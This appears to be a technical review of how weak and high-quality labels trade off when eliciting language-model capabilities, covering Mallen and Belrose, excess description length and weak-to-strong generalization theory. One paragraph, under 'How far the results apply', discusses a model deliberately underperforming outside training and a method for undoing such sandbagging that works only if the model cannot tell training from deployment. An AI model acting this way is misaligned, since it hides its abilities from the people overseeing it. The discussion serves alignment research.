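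The exact split may not matter much. At $1,025, all three versions of sequential SFT scored 82% at their best splits, though those splits differed widely. The plain version did best with 30% weak labels, which would be 420 weak and 980 high-quality labels if the developer spent the full budget. The versions with uncertainty sampling and the confidence loss did best with 90% weak labels, which would be about 4,860 weak and 540 high-quality labels for the same spending.

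*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for splitting an annotation budget between SFT and reinforcement learning. Many splits came within a few percent of the best one, and the range of good splits was wider for larger models. Splits that worked on a small model also worked on a large one, so a developer could search for a good split on a small model. This transfer between model sizes may not hold for label quality, since Mallen and Belrose's results suggest that the best mix changes with model size.

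### Prices, better weak labels and larger models

Mallen and Belrose conclude that the overall pattern isn't very sensitive to the price of weak labels. The price does matter a good deal to a developer with little money, as their figures for plain sequential SFT show:

| Budget | Weak labels at $0.01 | Weak labels at $0.10 | Weak labels at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| $65 | 74% | 70% | 56% |
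| $257 | 77% | 77% | 63% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 87% | 87% |

With a $17 budget, the model reaches 70% accuracy if weak labels cost one cent each, but does no better than guessing if they cost 50 cents. At $257, cutting the price from ten cents to one gains nothing, because the model has already learned most of what it can from weak labels. At $4,097, the price doesn't matter because the best plan uses no weak labels.

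The training procedure may partly explain this. Each stage trains on at most 20,000 examples (625 steps of 32), so weak labels beyond that number could not have helped even if they contained new information.

To vary the quality of the weak labels, Mallen and Belrose replaced the Qwen labeller with a version eight times as large, Qwen-1.5 4B. The mixed regime became less pronounced. Weak labels alone now improved the model more, which left less to correct with high-quality labels.

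Mallen and Belrose then varied the size of the model being trained, using Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. The weak labels came from davinci-002, an OpenAI model less capable than Llama-3 8B, and were 70.2% accurate. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't allow early stopping, so they trained all three models without it and imitated the service's other settings for the Llama models.

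Neither 256 nor 1,024 high-quality labels reliably elicited Llama-3 8B's knowledge about these questions, but the same numbers of labels elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service requires. Weak labels were therefore not worth buying for GPT-4o-mini at any budget, and the experiment couldn't show whether that model has a mixed regime.

If this pattern holds generally, the budget at which a developer should switch to high-quality labels falls as models grow. Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for this weak. GPT-4o-mini differed from the Llama models in more than size. OpenAI had already trained it to answer questions, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may include its own optimizations. Mallen and Belrose also had to use GPT-4o-mini's existing output layer, reading its answer from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", while the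 Llama models had to learn a new layer from scratch. Training that layer may have used up some of the labels in the Llama runs, so a developer who kept the original layer might need fewer. The comparison between the two Llama models is cleaner, but it covers only two models and one dataset.

### How far the results apply

The largest cost missing from the budget is training the labeller. Mallen and Belrose trained Qwen on 8,000 ground-truth labels for each task. At a dollar each, these labels would cost $8,000, almost twice the largest budget in the tables above. A developer who had them could train Llama on them directly, without weak labels. If the developer has to train the cheap labeller instead of hiring people who already have the skill, the quantity-dominant and mixed regimes could shrink or disappear.

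Qwen also labelled the 8,000 examples it had trained on, probably more accurately than new ones. These 8,000 make up at least 14% of the pool, and more in the smaller datasets. The weak labels may therefore be somewhat more accurate than the model's labels for new examples would be.

Another difficulty is that Qwen's mistakes may not resemble a hurried person's, a doubt that Burns and colleagues raise about small models in general. For this reason, an early commenter on the paper in an online forum asked for experiments with human labellers. The commenter also asked for cleaner comparisons across model sizes and for more relevant data, in particular judgements of which attempt is better out of two at a difficult agentic task (one in which an AI takes many steps by itself).

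None of the seven datasets resembles that. Their questions have two possible answers, and their subject matter is common in pretraining text, which makes the knowledge easier to elicit. Mallen and Belrose expect additional problems when a model has to write its answer or learn from reward, because it may rarely produce a good answer to reward. They also say it is unclear how closely their tasks match ones that human experts find hard. Judging whether a program is secure is further from pretraining text than judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

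The results also don't cover very high accuracy. The best average in the main experiment was 88%, and the benchmarks contain too many errors to measure accuracy above 99%. A developer who relies on a model to find security flaws might well need accuracy that high. Mallen and Belrose suggest that high-quality labels might matter more at that level, because they settle the borderline cases, or less, because a model that can be so reliable probably has a clear internal representation of the task that is easy to elicit.

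Finally, the experiment assumes that the model isn't working against its trainers. A model might give correct answers on the kinds of example it sees in training and deliberately wrong ones elsewhere. Labels from the training examples can't distinguish this behaviour from honesty, and for some inputs training may bring it out more easily than honesty. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports restoring the abilities of models trained to underperform on purpose, but the method depended on the models being unable to tell training from deployment.

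### Related experiments before and since

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication, or an extension that varies the same mix of labels on newer models, but several studies are relevant to parts of the result.

The two-stage order has a precedent. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model than Llama, on eight language datasets with weak labels, many of them from simple rules such as keyword searches. It compared a plain baseline, which fine-tunes on the weak labels first and then on a few clean ones, with elaborate methods for handling noisy labels. The baseline did at least as well. With 50 clean labels per class, however, the weak stage added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets, compared with training on the clean labels alone.

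Zhu and colleagues also show why validation labels belong in the budget. The elaborate methods relied on clean validation labels that their inventors treated as free. When Zhu and colleagues used weak labels to choose the training settings and stopping point, the methods hardly improved on the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose also validate their weak stage on weak labels, so a few dollars' worth of high-quality validation labels might have improved their results at small budgets.

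Fifty labels per class is only 100 for a yes-or-no task, far below the $1,000 or so at which Mallen and Belrose's model could do without weak labels. Some of the difference probably comes from the datasets. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that on four of six older datasets, training on fewer than 200 clean labels caught up with training that also used weak labels. Catching up took more than 1,000 clean labels on each of two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories. In a legal task with nine classes of very unequal size, the 200 clean labels available still left a gap of 5%. With many classes, a small set of clean labels contains few examples of each and may miss rare classes altogether. Yes-or-no tasks with balanced answers may therefore understate the value of weak labels.

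Other studies have found that a small number of good labels can add a lot to a large cheap dataset. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) found that replacing 125 of 5,000 synthetic training examples with human-written ones reliably improved models for fact verification and question answering. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni et al. (2026) trained models to report how confident they should be in their answers. They started with a cheap signal, how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and then used 1,000 labels that said whether answers were correct. The result was close to what full supervision achieved with more than 500 times as many correctness labels.

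*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports an experiment on human preferences. Unlike Mallen and Belrose's experiment, this one includes the cost of training the cheap labeller in the budget. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 original labels, then used it to label a much larger set of examples. For models of several sizes, training on the probe's labels worked better than training on 1,000 original labels but worse than training on 2,500. Cheap labels can therefore be worth using even when the developer pays to train the labeller, provided that 500 labels are enough to train it.

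Studies with real prices show that cheap labels aren't always weak. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human labels with labels from a language model for training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. For one classifier, $316 worth of human labels gave an F1 score of 0.726 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms), while the same number of machine labels cost $4 and gave 0.760. Buying 25,000 machine labels for $29 raised this to 0.771. There was no trade-off between price and quality for this classifier, because the cheap labels were also better. Human labels remained ahead for one of the four classifiers tested.

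*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) found the more familiar result, that human labels work better than machine labels. Classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels scored about three points higher than those trained on the same number of machine labels. Using 11,451 machine labels, 7.6 times as many, reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. All the machine labels together cost less than 70 cents, so almost any budget would cover them.

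*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) is the recent work closest to Mallen and Belrose's question. It compares human and synthetic preference data, which developers use to teach a model which of two answers is better, on a fixed dollar budget. Synthetic data gave better results at small budgets. As the budget grew, human data came to match it for making answers more helpful, but not for improving summaries. This pattern held when human examples cost between $1.00 and $1.60 each. The helpfulness result resembles the shift from quantity to quality in Mallen and Belrose's experiment, while the summary result shows that the crossover may lie beyond any budget a developer tests.

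Google has compared the two extremes using human labellers for both. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) fine-tuned two small Gemini models to recognise unsafe advertisements, using either about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers or a few hundred from experts. They measured the models' agreement with experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two sets of labels worked about equally well for the model with 1.8 billion weights. For the model with 3.25 billion, the expert labels raised agreement from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. This fits the idea that larger models need fewer labels but benefit more from good ones. However, Krause and Chang also chose the experts' examples for being hard to classify, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with 5% of the crowdworkers'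 examples, so the gain can't be attributed to label quality alone. They didn't test a mixture of expert and crowdworker labels.

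## Why a few labels can be enough, and how model size matters

A hundred yes-or-no labels contain at most 100 bits of information, about as much as a dozen characters of plain text, which is too little to explain how to recognise insecure code. A model that becomes good at it after a hundred labels must therefore have had most of the skill beforehand. The labels only had to identify which of the many things the model could already compute about a program was the one its developers wanted. In principle, ten bits are enough to pick one item out of 1,024.

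Teaching a model a new skill takes more labels than eliciting one it already has, because the labels have to supply the skill's content. Test scores alone aren't enough to tell which has happened, since a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same poor score before training and the same improvement afterwards. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the bits a model absorbs from its labels.

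### Counting the bits

Their measure uses prequential (predictive sequential) coding, which treats learning as a problem of sending a message. Alice has a set of programs with labels, and Bob has the same programs without the labels. Both start with identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Alice sends the first label in a code based on the model's prediction, so labels the model expects take fewer bits. If the model gives a label probability p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. That bit count is also the model's loss on the example. Alice and Bob then both train on the label, which keeps their copies identical, and go on to the next one. At the end Bob has all the labels and the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights.

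Some of the bits that Alice sends don't reflect anything the model could learn, because even the finished model can't predict every label perfectly. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. The result is the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σ (loss on each example before training on it) − n × (final test loss)

Here n is the number of training examples, and the final test loss is the trained model's average loss on examples it has not seen. Take an invented case with five programs:

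| Program | Probability of the correct label before training on it | Loss in bits (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 84% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.25 |

The losses add up to 3 bits. Suppose the trained model typically gives the correct label of a new program a probability of 87%, a loss of 0.2 bits. The total loss on five new labels would then be 1 bit, so EDL is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which was enough to take this model from guessing to fairly confident correct answers.

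A model that has to learn the skill from nothing might give each of the five labels a probability of 50%, for a total of 5 bits, and finish with a test loss of 0.95. Its EDL is 5 − (5 × 0.95) = 0.25 bits. That is less than the first model absorbed, but this model still has nearly everything to learn. A low EDL alone therefore doesn't indicate elicitation, which should be judged by how many bits a model needs to reach a given level of performance.

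Developers can calculate EDL from ordinary training records, without knowing how good the best possible model would be. The value depends on the training procedure, and with only five examples it would also depend heavily on which five were used. Weak labels can also distort EDL, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. If labellers make a systematic error and the model learns it, EDL counts that error as information the model has absorbed.

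### What a single label can settle

Donoway and colleagues use simple imaginary learners to show how EDL behaves. If the labels are coin tosses, each one takes one bit to send during training, and each new one still takes one bit afterwards. For n labels, EDL is n − n = 0 however much the model is trained, because memorising the labels doesn't help it predict new ones.

A weak label carries more information than a coin toss but less than a perfect label. If a random fifth of binary labels are wrong, even a model that gets every answer right can predict only 80% of them, and encoding each label still takes an average of 0.72 bits. That leaves at most 0.28 bits per label for learning. A model that needs ten bits to identify its task would need at least 36 of these labels, compared with ten perfect ones.

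How much a learner can infer from one label also depends on which rules it is choosing among. A learner choosing among eight equally likely rules has three bits of uncertainty. If each rule would give a different written answer to some question, one labeled answer to that question identifies the right rule. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for the answer "4" or for a description such as "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows which.

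A learner usually needs more examples when the labels are yes-or-no. If eight rules remain and each label eliminates half of them, the learner needs three well-chosen examples to find the right one. But a single surprising label can be enough. If seven of the eight rules predict "secure", one predicts "vulnerable", and the label is "vulnerable", only one rule remains. The learner gave this label a probability of one eighth, so it takes three bits to send. Donoway and colleagues state a ceiling of one bit for a yes-or-no example, which is correct on average, but a surprising label can exceed it.

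A skill with many separate parts behaves differently, because the model needs at least one example of each part. If there are 100 equally common kinds of flaw, the model needs about 520 randomly chosen examples, on average, to see them all. EDL per example rises until the training set reaches about 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the kinds, and then declines. In elicitation it declines from the start, because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples.

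The format of the answers can hide this difference. A model quickly learns to begin with "The answer is", so the first few examples produce quick improvement unrelated to the skill. EDL per example then falls, and may rise again once the model starts to learn the skill. A developer who stopped at 20 labels could mistake teaching for elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, without the words around it.

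### Measurements on real models

Donoway and colleagues preview a companion set of experiments to the framework, on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. When the experimenters shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell almost to zero, as expected. In the most persuasive test, they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then measured how much information a related task required. The earlier teaching reduced the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern of EDL changed from the one seen in teaching to the one seen in elicitation. Because the experimenters changed what the models knew beforehand, this is evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference.

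*Bits That Count* (2026), which appears to be the full companion study, reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to reach a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

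Elicitation also requires changing very little of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it. A hundred 32-bit weights can store no more than 400 characters of text, so most of the skill must already have been in the rest of the model.

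### Predicting how many labels a task needs

A developer can measure EDL only after buying labels and training on them. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, try to predict from 32 labels how many a task will need. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks from law, medicine, finance and other fields, with 50 to 5,000 examples each. Accuracy rose with only 50 examples on some tasks, but on others it hardly moved at first and then jumped. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning didn't reliably predict which pattern a task would follow, as one would expect if a model can score low either because its skill is hidden or because it lacks the skill.

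Their predictor uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would push the model's weights. If most examples push in similar directions, learning from one helps with the others, and a few may be enough. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabelled examples and find the tenth on which it is least confident.
2. Label 32 examples from that group.
3. Compare the gradients of every pair, giving 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.
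4. Take the median of these values.

A formula fitted to other tasks converts the median into a curve of expected accuracy against the number of labels. If the curve's logarithmic scale runs from one example to 5,000, Je and Raffel's formulas imply that reaching 80% of the improvement they consider achievable takes about 510 examples with a median of 0.5 and about 1,800 with a median of 0.1.

The predictions are useful but rough. Je and Raffel score each task's data efficiency from 0 to 1, and their predictions were off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for simpler predictors. A developer who bought 5,000 labels at the outset to reach that 80% target would waste 3,209 of them on average. One who followed the prediction would waste 748 and need one extra training run. Buying labels in stages and retraining each time would waste none but take four extra runs. If a label takes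 hours of expert work and a training run costs a few dollars, buying in stages is clearly better, unless the experts take too long to deliver each batch.

The method made larger errors on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, where the model was still below about 75% of human-level performance after 10,000 examples. Both require a wide range of factual knowledge, so much of the training on them may be teaching the model new facts. The formula also has to be fitted again for each new model. The 32 labels probably need to be correct, because flipping a label on a yes-or-no task roughly reverses that example's gradient. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, about a third of the pairs contain exactly one wrong label and would give a misleading comparison.

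### Demonstrations or comparisons

When a model has to write its answers, the developer must also decide what kind of label to buy. An expert can write a demonstration for the model to imitate during SFT, or compare two existing answers and mark the better one. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, split a fixed number of examples between these two kinds of label. They trained on demonstrations first, then on comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one while discouraging large changes from the starting model.

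They trained models with fewer than 10 billion weights in over 1,000 runs, using budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. The four tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best results generally came from spending more on comparisons, often with three comparisons for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

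Spending the whole budget on comparisons worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The pretrained Llama model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to work step by step. DPO on 10,000 comparisons led it to show some working but didn't teach it the required format, and accuracy hardly improved. Spending 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed the format and made the comparisons far more effective. Raghavendra and colleagues report gains of 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This resembles the format effect that Donoway and colleagues describe. A few examples teach the model how to answer, and the rest of the budget achieves little until it has learned this.

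These results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. That is about right for human labour, since Raghavendra and colleagues cite published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. When they used GPT-4o to produce the mathematics data, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison ($0.0023 against $0.0011). They also simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 and found that, beyond the initial few, demonstrations were worth buying only on small budgets or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

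### Carrying a split from a small model to a large one

The earlier finding that good splits carry over from small models to large ones comes from *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, a September 2026 study of the same four tasks. The researchers used models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families with up to 14 billion weights, and budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They tried five splits, ranging from no demonstrations to only demonstrations. The second stage used either DPO or reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

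With models of 7 and 8 billion weights, the splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. This is compatible with the finding that a good split can replace four times as much data, because returns diminish as the budget grows. A loss of a few percent in performance can then cancel out the benefit of thousands of extra examples.

The recommended procedure is to test the five splits on the smallest model in the family, note which come within 5% or 10% of the best, and use the middle of that range for the large model. At the 5% tolerance, this chose an acceptable split in 94.3% of cases. It also did better than dividing the budget equally. For helpfulness on Llama models, splits taken from the small model were acceptable 95% of the time, compared with 20% for an equal split.

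The procedure reduces the computing needed, but not the number of labels. To test every split of a 10,000-example budget, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons, twice as many labels as the budget allows. The researchers put the computing cost of the five small runs at about $2, which excludes the labels. At the human prices above, the additional labels would cost thousands of dollars. The search makes more sense when a machine produces the labels for a fraction of a cent each.

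The finding that larger models tolerate a wider range of splits also needs some care, because tolerance is measured relative to each model's score. A 10% tolerance allows a model that scores 80 to lose eight points, but one that scores 20 to lose only two. When the researchers allowed every model the same loss in points, the range still widened with size for the Qwen models they retested, but it narrowed for Llama models on mathematics. Splits carried over from small models still worked for large ones in most of these tests.

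Below 5,000 examples, the results were too noisy for the main analysis. Adding data sometimes made a model worse, and the ranking of the splits changed from one budget to the next. When the researchers included budgets of 1,000 examples or more, the trends were still visible but weaker, especially for instruction following. This gap matters for elicitation, where a few hundred labels may be all a model needs. Every budget in Mallen and Belrose's main tables would buy fewer than 5,000 high-quality labels.

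### Whether larger models favour better labels

Neither study of demonstrations and comparisons varied label accuracy, so they provide little evidence about Shlegeris's conjecture that the developers of very capable models may do best with fewer and much more expensive labels. A comparison is a different kind of information from a demonstration, rather than a weaker form of it, and an expert can provide either one carefully or carelessly.

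The evidence that larger models need fewer labels is more direct. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on step-by-step solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason. Training on just 29 solutions brought out substantial reasoning ability in the model with 32 billion weights. The models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of such solutions. The largest model also improved substantially when the researchers trained only a tiny set of added weights, so having more weights to train doesn't explain its gains. The result fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that a few hundred good labels were enough for Llama-3 70B but not for Llama-3 8B. But all 29 solutions came from R1, a capable source, and nobody compared them with a larger number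 of poor ones.

If larger models do need fewer labels, high-quality labels might also become the better choice at smaller budgets, because the developer can soon afford all the good labels the model needs, while weak labels still carry their systematic error. In the invented budget model from earlier, high-quality labels overtook weak ones once the budget could buy about 144 high-quality labels. If a larger model needs only a tenth as many labels of either kind to reach the same random error, that crossover falls to about 14. This assumes that the larger model learns its labellers' systematic mistakes as thoroughly as the small one does. If it learned only a tenth as much of that error, the crossover would go back up to 144.

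## What a model inherits from its labellers' mistakes

In the study that introduced weak-to-strong generalization, Burns and colleagues trained student models on labels from a smaller supervisor model, then compared the students' answers with the supervisor's. Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though training pushed all of them to reproduce its labels. If the same holds for human labellers, the budget at which high-quality labels start to outperform weak ones falls more slowly with model size than the number of labels a model needs does. But how much a student copies also depends on the task and the kind of mistake.

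### Weak supervision on three kinds of task

All the models came from the GPT-4 family and shared an architecture and pretraining data, but the largest had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tried many pairs of supervisor and student on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling. A reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer, and developers train a chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward-modelling data came from the training of ChatGPT's reward models.

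| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, as yes-or-no questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little benefit |

Nearly every student outperformed its supervisor. In chess, however, some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without any fine-tuning, so training on weak labels can make a model worse. The reward-modelling result is discouraging because AI companies pay people to compare answers. At a PGR of 0.1, training on weak labels gives only a tenth of the improvement over the supervisor that training on the original human labels would have given. First training the student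 on the text of the answers, without the preferences, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

The confidence loss didn't help in Mallen and Belrose's experiment, but here it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It was slightly harmful for smaller students. EleutherAI, which used the same pair of models as Mallen and Belrose, estimates that this pair falls in the range of sizes where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect.

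EleutherAI's experiment is also a replication with open models. The student did better than its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement (on four others, every model was almost perfect). Students still usually fall short of models trained on ground truth. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to filter weak labels, notes this about the early research.

Because pretraining text may make the language tasks easier, Burns and colleagues also tested image classification. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a newer model that had learned from images alone, without category names. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and its student 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for the same student trained on correct labels. That is a PGR of about 0.4, so a student can outperform its labeller without having seen the answers in pretraining.

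### Which mistakes the student copies

A student model that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably more agreement. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the two must give the same wrong answer to at least 10% of the questions.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the first pass through the data was over. The student was learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes rather than memorising particular examples, since each example was new. In such cases, buying more weak labels can make the model worse. Burns and colleagues expect that plain training on unlimited weak labels would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

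Burns and colleagues also tested which kinds of mistake a student learns, using science questions from SciQ. They took a language model's internal representation of each question, a long list of numerical features, and trained simple classifiers on it. The supervisors could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor's mistakes exactly. The student hardly improved on its supervisors. They then randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the supervisors' accuracy. A student trained on these labels became far more accurate than the labels.

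In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it reproduced the systematic mistakes but not the random ones.

Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes, and PGR varied greatly between them. When all the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the student learned the mistakes much faster than it learned a weak model's. When the wrong labels were random, the student's accuracy often improved throughout training.

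In the most extreme test in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", every question included the supervisor's answer, so the student only had to repeat it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A model that could predict exactly what a human labeller would write might likewise perform little better than the labeller.

### Why a student can beat its teacher

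Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain the improvement geometrically. Suppose that labellers score pieces of code for the severity of their flaws, and that training adjusts only the student's last layer. The student's score is then a weighted sum of features that it learned in pretraining. All the scoring rules it can produce this way form a flat surface, like a plane in ordinary space. The labellers' rule usually lies off the plane, because some of their mistakes depend on things that the student's features don't capture. Training finds the point on the plane that is closest to the labellers' rule. If the true rule lies on the plane, the three points form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

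student's error = labellers' error − misfit

Error means the average squared difference from the true scores, and misfit means the average squared difference between the trained student's scores and the labellers'. If the labellers' error is 4 and the misfit is 1.5, the student's error is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The student drops the part of the labellers' error that points away from the plane and inherits the part that lies along it.

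A developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but can use the formula to test accuracy only if the student can learn the true rule. Misfit alone doesn't show whether it can, because a student with hardly any useful features would also misfit its labels badly.

The formula also assumes unlimited weak labels. For n labels, Charikar and colleagues' bound on the student's error has extra terms inversely proportional to the fourth root of n, so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels. More labels bring the student closer to the nearest point on the plane, but a student at that point still reproduces every labelling mistake it can represent.

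*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with its usual training loss. Its main proof, like the original one, assumes that the student's possible rules form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The rules that full fine-tuning can reach generally don't form a convex set.

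Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop that condition and don't require the true rule to be within reach. Their inequality holds on average over many possible training runs and contains an extra term, which vanishes when the student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from one teacher to the next but not those that all of them share, so such a student would still inherit a misconception common to its labellers.

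*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other explanations: the student can represent more than its teacher, it is trained with heavier or different regularization (a penalty on complicated rules), or its training stops before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. EleutherAI describes the effect as a contest between the labels, which the supervisor's rule fits better, and what the student learned in pretraining, which favours the true rule. That would explain why accuracy can rise and then fall, since each label adds to the evidence for the supervisor's rule.

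### Equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the consequences for a developer who has several weak supervisors and must decide how far to trust each. They allow for a true rule that the student can't fully represent:

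student's error = A + inherited error

The student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. It beats the supervisor only if the part it doesn't inherit is larger than A, the error the student would have after training on perfect labels.

In their simplest example, A is 2 and the two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2. The student can represent all of one supervisor's error and none of the other's.

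| Whose error the student can represent | Error of a student taught by the supervisor with error 8 | Error of a student taught by the supervisor with error 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor with error 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The supervisor with error 8 | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The supervisors' average error is 5 in both rows, but the students' average error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the top row, the supervisor with four times the error is the better teacher, and its student does as well as one with perfect labels. Something similar could happen with code reviewers if one gets careless in the afternoon and another marks all test code as dangerous. The student can't tell from the code when it was reviewed, so it can't learn the afternoon mistakes, but it can easily recognise test code and learn to mark it as dangerous. The careless reviewer could make more mistakes and still be the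 better teacher, given enough labels for those mistakes to average out.

Li and Cai also prove that knowing the size of every supervisor's error, and how the errors overlap, isn't generally enough to predict the student's error, which could lie anywhere between A and A plus the full error of the labels. In a simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they followed a pattern. All the experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how large the discrepancy is for real supervisors.

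### Two worlds that look the same without clean labels

A developer might hope to find out which supervisors to trust by comparing their labels on a huge collection of examples. Li and Cai construct a case in which this can't work. Each example has three features, u, z and v, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The supervisors score an example as follows:

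- Supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- Supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

A student of supervisor 1 learns the rule 2u + z, and a student of supervisor 2 learns −2u + z. The true score is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v. The examples, the supervisors' scores and the trained students are the same in both cases, so the developer cannot use them to tell which score is the true one.

Now suppose the developer trains on a weighted average of the two scores, with weight w on supervisor 1 and 1 − w on supervisor 2. The student learns

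(4w − 2)u + z

If the true score is ½u + v, the best weight makes 4w − 2 equal to ½, so w is 5/8 for supervisor 1 and 3/8 for supervisor 2. If the true score is the opposite, the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8. The student's squared error is 2 with the right weights and 3 if they are swapped. Equal weights give 2.25 in either case, and no method that uses only unlabelled data can guarantee a better expected result. The developer also can't tell whether training a student is worthwhile, because the squared error of supervisor 1's student is one point higher than supervisor 1's own in one case and three points lower in the other.

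Clean labels resolve this. If the developer knew there were only these two possibilities, a single exact label would be enough, because the true scores in the two worlds have opposite signs. Otherwise, the developer can estimate the missing coefficient of u by multiplying each clean label by the example's value of u and averaging the results. With n exact labels for random examples, the expected extra error is 1/n. Four labels therefore give the same expected extra error as equal weights, and 100 reduce it to 0.01.

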